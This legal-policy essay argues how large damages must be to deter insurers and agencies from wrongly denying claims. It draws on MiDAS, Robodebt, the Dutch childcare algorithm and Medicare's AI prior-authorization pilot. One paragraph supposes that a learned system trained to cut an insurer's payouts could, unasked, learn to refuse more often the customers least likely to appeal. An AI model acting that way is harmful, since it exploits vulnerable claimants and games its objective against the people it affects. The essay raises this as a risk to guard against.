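Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $10,000 claim, 12 percent of such claimants appeal, and 80 percent of the appeals succeed. These are roughly the rates in Medicare Advantage. The insurer would pay in 9.6 percent of cases. If it owed only the benefit, with no added damages, it would pay $960 on average and keep $9,040.

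The insurer loses that gain only if it pays enough in the cases it loses to make up for those in which it pays nothing. If *H* is the harm and *p* is the chance of being held liable, the total payment should be *H* ÷ *p*. Here that is $10,000 ÷ 0.096, or about $104,000, a little over ten times the claim. If the homeowner also lost $3,000 in rent, the harm is $13,000 and the total rises to about $135,000.

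Few statutes come near this. Under Maryland's law, she could recover the benefit and at most $3,333 in legal fees, so the insurer would expect to pay $1,280, leaving out interest. Under Colorado's, she could recover $38,000, including $8,000 in fees. The insurer would then expect to pay about $3,650, which is still less than it would save by denying the claim.

Even those figures overstate the law's deterrent effect, because they assume that everyone who wins an appeal also collects damages. A claimant would normally have to bring a separate case, and few do. If appeals cost the insurer an average of $960 per wrongly refused claim and only one wrongly refused claimant in a hundred wins damages, each award would have to be $904,000 to offset the insurer's gain from refusing $10,000 claims. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages of more than about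 nine times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional, so courts could not usually award that much on a $10,000 claim.

The standard of fault affects *p* in the formula. Suppose one wrongly refused claimant in fifty sues. Half of those who sue can prove that the insurer was careless, but only a tenth can prove that it knew the refusal was unreasonable or was reckless about it. Under the negligence standard, one claimant in a hundred wins damages, as before. Under the *Anderson* test, only one in five hundred does, so each award would have to be about $4.5 million to have the same effect.

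Defenders of the *Anderson* test can answer that an insurer that makes an honest mistake is not gambling, so there is no gain to remove. That seems right for an adjuster who misreads a photograph, but less convincing for a company deciding how much to spend on testing its software, since each error in its favour that it doesn't look for is worth about $9,000 to it.

Sykes's doubts about juries also matter more as damages grow. If a wrong verdict adds $94,000 to the award, a one in ten chance of one makes contesting a doubtful $10,000 claim cost about as much, on average, as paying it. Regulators and the risk of losing customers also deter insurers to some extent, so the right multiple is lower than the formula gives, though nobody can say by how much.

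### When refusing costs almost nothing

Refusing a claim used to cost an insurer some staff time, which protected people with small claims. If an adjuster's work on a refusal costs $50, the insurer loses money by refusing a valid claim for less than about $55, because it keeps only 90.4 percent of the claim on average. A doctor earning $200 an hour who spends the 1.2 seconds alleged against Cigna costs 7 cents per refusal, so the insurer would save money by refusing nearly every valid claim.

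People with small claims also have the least reason to appeal. If only 2 percent of patients contest a wrongly refused $100 bill and 80 percent of them win, the insurer would have to pay each winner a total of $6,250, more than sixty times the bill, to wipe out its gain from the refusals. Few patients would hire a lawyer over a $100 bill, and the insurer can repeat the refusal 300,000 times.

A learned system could make the gamble worse by predicting who will appeal, even if nobody asked it to. A program trained to reduce an insurer's total payments might learn that some customers rarely contest refusals, and refuse them more often. The average appeal rate would then understate the insurer's gain, because the customers it refused would be less likely than average to appeal.

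### When appealing costs almost nothing

AI can also help the claimant. A chatbot can read a refusal letter, compare it with the policy and draft an appeal in minutes, a job that used to take a patient an evening or a doctor an unpaid hour. The table shows the effect on the $10,000 claim if many more people appealed, and if a program refused people who rarely appeal. Only the first row uses real rates.

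| | Claimants who appeal | Appeals that succeed | Insurer expects to pay | Total payment needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rates | 12% | 80% | $960 | $104,167 |
| Program refuses people who rarely appeal | 2% | 80% | $160 | $625,000 |
| AI drafts most appeals | 60% | 80% | $4,800 | $20,833 |
| AI drafts most appeals, and more of them fail | 60% | 50% | $3,000 | $33,333 |

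Easier appeals would provide much of the deterrence that damages provide now. If 60 percent of claimants appealed, damages of about two or three times the claim would be enough, and Colorado's $38,000 would exceed that. The insurer would also learn more about its own mistakes. At present appeal rates, the share of its refusals that would be reversed if every claimant appealed could be anywhere from 10 to 98 percent. If 60 percent appealed and 80 percent of them won, the range would narrow to 48 to 88 percent, and an insurer that kept denying claims the same way could hardly plead ignorance in a Milwaukee court.

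Chatbots may not improve the appeals process much. People with bad claims can use them too, and an insurer facing five times as many appeals would be tempted to let a program answer them. Cost is also only one reason people don't appeal. Some patients don't know they can, and a vague refusal letter gives a chatbot little to respond to.

The clearest evidence that claimants are already using AI comes from large lawsuits. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI ‘Revolution’ Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements*, describes plaintiffs' lawyers who analyse their opponents' arguments with AI and test their own on as many as 1,200 online mock jurors, at less than $60 each. In one abuse case, the mock juries suggested that even a poor result at trial would bring $77 million. The plaintiff's lawyers went to trial despite a $15 million offer and won $485 million. A mock jury of that size could cost up to $72,000,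 which no lawyer would spend on a single flooded kitchen but one might spend when representing all 2,700 homeowners whom one flawed program had refused.

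## The same question when a government agency decides eligibility

Government agencies also use software to decide who gets money. Someone who loses unemployment pay or welfare this way has no insurance contract, so she cannot sue for bad faith. She can usually appeal for the benefit itself. To recover anything more, she generally has to show that officials violated the constitution or committed some separate wrong. She must often prove fault at least as serious as Wisconsin's test requires for insurers.

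### Carelessness and the constitution

The US Constitution forbids a state to take a person's property without due process of law, which ordinarily means notice and a chance to be heard. Unemployment benefits count as property. But in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that an official's negligence does not violate the Due Process Clause. A prisoner had slipped on a pillow that a deputy left on the jail stairs. The Court thought that ruling for him would "trivialize" the old principle of due process, and it left careless injuries to state tort law.

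State law may not provide a remedy either. In the companion case, *Davidson v. Cannon*, officials negligently failed to protect a prisoner, and another inmate seriously injured him. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his constitutional claim even though a New Jersey statute shielded the officials from liability for such injuries.

*Daniels* is less of an obstacle to a benefits claimant than it first appears, because an agency that seizes her tax refund intends to take the money, even if it was careless in deciding that she owed it. A court can then ask whether the agency gave her adequate notice and a hearing, without deciding what anybody knew.

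Immunity is usually the bigger obstacle. A state can generally refuse to be sued for damages in federal court, and its officials have qualified immunity unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. Federal officials have even more protection. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) describes how *Egbert v. Boule*, decided that year, all but ended suits for damages directly under the US Constitution unless Congress has authorised them. Congress allows some negligence suits against the federal government itself, but not over many decisions that involve official discretion.

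### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency switched on a rules-based system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Judge Alice Batchelder explained in her partial dissent from the federal Sixth Circuit's decision in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that MiDAS compared people's benefits with the wages their employers reported each quarter, and spread those wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. If a woman drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March, MiDAS treated her as having earned $100 a week throughout the quarter, so her January benefits looked improper.

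MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that never mentioned fraud. She could deny giving false information, but the program ignored that answer. If she ticked "I needed the money", or did not reply within ten days, it found that she had committed fraud. Most fraud findings were against people who had not replied. The program searched back six years and used the addresses it had on file, so thousands of letters came back undeliverable.

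The agency demanded the benefits back, a penalty of four times their value, and interest of 1 percent a month. An improper payment of $400 could become a debt of $3,232 after four years. State auditors later found that more than 90 percent of calls to the number on the agency's letters went unanswered. The agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS, so a public agency can also gain from mistakes that few people contest.

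The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), a state review of some of the cases found that the system had been wrong in 93 percent of them. Judge Batchelder noted that others had since questioned that figure. A better figure comes from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers all 62,784 fraud cases that nobody had appealed.

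| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

About 70 percent of the findings were wrong. The review covered unappealed cases, so it avoids the main weakness of an overturn rate, which counts only cases that people appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7 percent of the total. Investigators seem to have reduced errors, though they may have received different kinds of cases, and the agency still reversed nearly half of their findings.

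The reversals overturned findings of fraud, but did not always cancel the debt. In most of them, the agency concluded that people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Wage averaging, which the US Labor Department had by then disallowed, explained 72 percent of the reversals in an earlier batch, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency refunded more than $20.8 million.

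### Two lawsuits over MiDAS

Patti Cahoo learned that she owed Michigan $34,475 when she saw the debt on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy. She and others sued agency staff and the private contractors who helped build MiDAS. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let a due process claim go ahead on the allegation that the agency had taken people's property without warning them.

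The plaintiffs then collected evidence about what managers knew. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and adviser at the agency, had repeatedly recommended against using decision trees to find fraud. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, testified that the agency had known before then that its forms might be deficient. The forms listed her as the person who authorised them, and the trial judge found no sign that she had tried to change them. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan denied both officials immunity.

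The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in June 2023, by two votes to one. By then the trial judge had refused to certify a class, and only four plaintiffs remained. The evidence showed that the agency had sent each of them notices and allowed 30 days to protest before it took any money. No earlier case clearly established that such a procedure was inadequate. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton, writing for the majority, found MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" but would have decided the same way if people had done all the work.

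Batchelder thought a jury should decide whether the two supervisors had knowingly broken the law. The majority thought the evidence of what the supervisors knew made no difference, because qualified immunity depended on what earlier cases had settled. The same evidence could have won a bad faith suit in Milwaukee. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending when the court ruled.

Claimants did better against the state itself. Grant Bauserman protested in time when the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. It took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway, then accepted in September that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. He sued under the Michigan constitution.

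In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people can recover damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless another adequate remedy exists. They also held the state liable for its agents' violations, so Bauserman did not have to show that a supervisor was personally responsible. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed damages, but would have denied them in this case. The court has separately held that governmental immunity is no defence to these claims, according to *Michigan*, the Institute for Justice's profile of the state's law.

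The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that nearly 10,000 people had come forward. So few of them qualified partly because a 2019 ruling in the same case barred anyone who had not acted within six months of losing their money.

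### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was also rules-based, and its central rule was simpler. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services took people's income from tax records, divided it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaging assigned her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If she could not explain the difference, the department recorded a debt against her.

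The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The judgment also links some deaths to the debts.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, which required officials to consider what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015, officials advised ministers in a briefing that the law would need to change. By 3 March, a draft Cabinet proposal omitted averaging and stated that no legislation was required and, falsely, that the government would assess income as before. The minister responsible,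 Scott Morrison, knew of the earlier advice. The commission concluded that he "chose not to inquire" why it had changed.

The commission found that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years. During that time another minister, Alan Tudge, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power.

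These findings mattered because they supported a claim for misfeasance in public office. A claimant must prove that an official exceeded his powers, that harm followed, and that he knew of or was recklessly indifferent to both the excess and the likely harm. The tort punishes abuse of office, which does not include honestly misreading a statute. The knowledge requirement resembles the *Anderson* test, except that an insurer need only know that its refusal is groundless and need not foresee the harm.

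Justice Jonathan Beach thought that what individual officials knew would have been a main issue at trial, but that holding the government responsible for those officials would have been "smooth sailing". Comment d of section 20A follows the same reasoning by treating an employee's knowledge as the insurer's.

### Would a negligence rule have paid people sooner?

| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
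| Automated findings | October 2013 to August 2015 | July 2015 to November 2019 |
| Class action filed | 2015 | November 2019 |
| Evidence of officials' knowledge becomes public | By 2021, through a separate lawsuit | 2022 to 2023, through the Royal Commission |
| First settlement approved | January 2024, for $20 million | June 2021, for about A$112 million |
| Later settlement approved | None | June 2026, for A$475 million in compensation |

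In Michigan, proving carelessness would have been fairly easy early on. The Labor Department reported in November 2015 that the agency's forms did not clearly explain why it suspected people, and the 93 percent figure appeared a year later. But Bauserman's case took years because the courts had to decide whether he had sued in time and whether he could claim damages. A negligence rule would have helped only if the legislature had also waived the state's immunity.

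Australia offers a better test, because the claimants pleaded negligence from the start and settled within 19 months. But the negligence claim may have contributed little to the settlement, because the claimants also sued for unjust enrichment, a claim to recover money the government had no right to keep, which does not depend on fault. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the payment as interest, which suggests it compensated people for being without their money, not for distress. Henderson's model statute would likewise make an insurer pay interest without proof of fault.

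Evidence of what the government knew considerably increased the compensation. After the Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, two members of the class sought to reopen the 2021 settlement. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, plus costs. People who had repaid unlawful debts can take A$1,750 without proving anything more, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that about 125,000 people had registered. The administrators expect to finish paying individual claims in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

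A rule that compensated people for careless harm could have given many of them this money around 2021. But if no inquiry follows, a quick settlement for negligence may end the case before anyone discovers what officials knew. These claimants had given up their claims in the first settlement, and they could pursue the larger one only because a government inquiry had exposed the documents and the government then agreed to set the first settlement aside.

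The usual objection to a lower standard is that fear of lawsuits would make officials timid. The Sixth Circuit gave a version of this objection when it described qualified immunity as a balance between people's rights and officials' ability to do their jobs. The objection is weaker if the agency pays instead of the official, as in *Bauserman*. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, much as other policyholders bear the cost of an insurer's mistakes.

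### Learned systems, and Medicare's pilot

Investigators could trace the decision to use averaging because somebody had proposed the rule and others had warned against it. A machine-learning system may leave fewer such decisions to trace. The Dutch tax authority used one to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. It was trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff could not see why it had flagged a family.

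The model was one part of a wider scandal in which the authority made tens of thousands of parents repay large sums, often over small errors. The government resigned in January 2021. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, without requiring them to prove what any official knew.

The largest current American experiment is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. Traditional Medicare rarely requires doctors to ask permission before treating a patient. Since 1 January 2026, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for certain procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. The pilot runs until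 the end of 2031.

The companies receive a percentage of the savings they produce. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, quotes a finding by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". If a company earned a tenth of the savings, it would get $100 for refusing a $1,000 injection and nothing for approving it.

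Three rules limit the temptation to deny requests. A human clinician must review every denial, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and CMS lowers the pay of companies that score badly on quality. CMS may also remove a company from the pilot, and it believes the companies have no incentive to deny requests, according to DLA Piper (2026). That belief seems optimistic. If patients appeal as rarely as Medicare Advantage members do, a company would lose its payment on only about one wrongful denial in ten.

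These penalties also don't compensate a patient who waited in pain. If she sued, she would face the limits on claims against the federal government and its officials. Suing the company might be easier, though federal contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity.

The most careful evidence so far comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. Over the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15 percent in the pilot states relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent, according to Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Other treatments did not change significantly. The study cannot show whether patients needed the care they went without, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate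 drop*. Appeals would not show this either, because a doctor who stops requesting a procedure receives no denial to appeal.

Delays are easier to document. According to a report by Senator Cantwell's office, approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals used to take one to three days but were taking 15 to 20 by April. Nearly 100 patients there were waiting for injections. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that some doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

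The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes them as showing widespread delays and denials and reports of patient harm. An October release contained the agency's letters to four of the six companies. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, which reviews requests in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and blamed a rushed start. In March, CMS wrote to Virtix Health, the Washington reviewer, about blank or incomplete letters and patterns of denials that raised questions.

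Congress has not stopped the pilot. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's attempt to cut off its funding stalled. Stopgap funding for the government expires on 11 December, so lawmakers could try again in the next spending bill.

Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. They would still matter in a dispute over fault. Most concern delays and paperwork, but the letter to Virtix put the company on notice that its refusals themselves might be wrong. Anyone trying to prove what the company knew could start from the date of that letter. It became public within eight months, while the legal advice against Robodebt took about eight years to come out.
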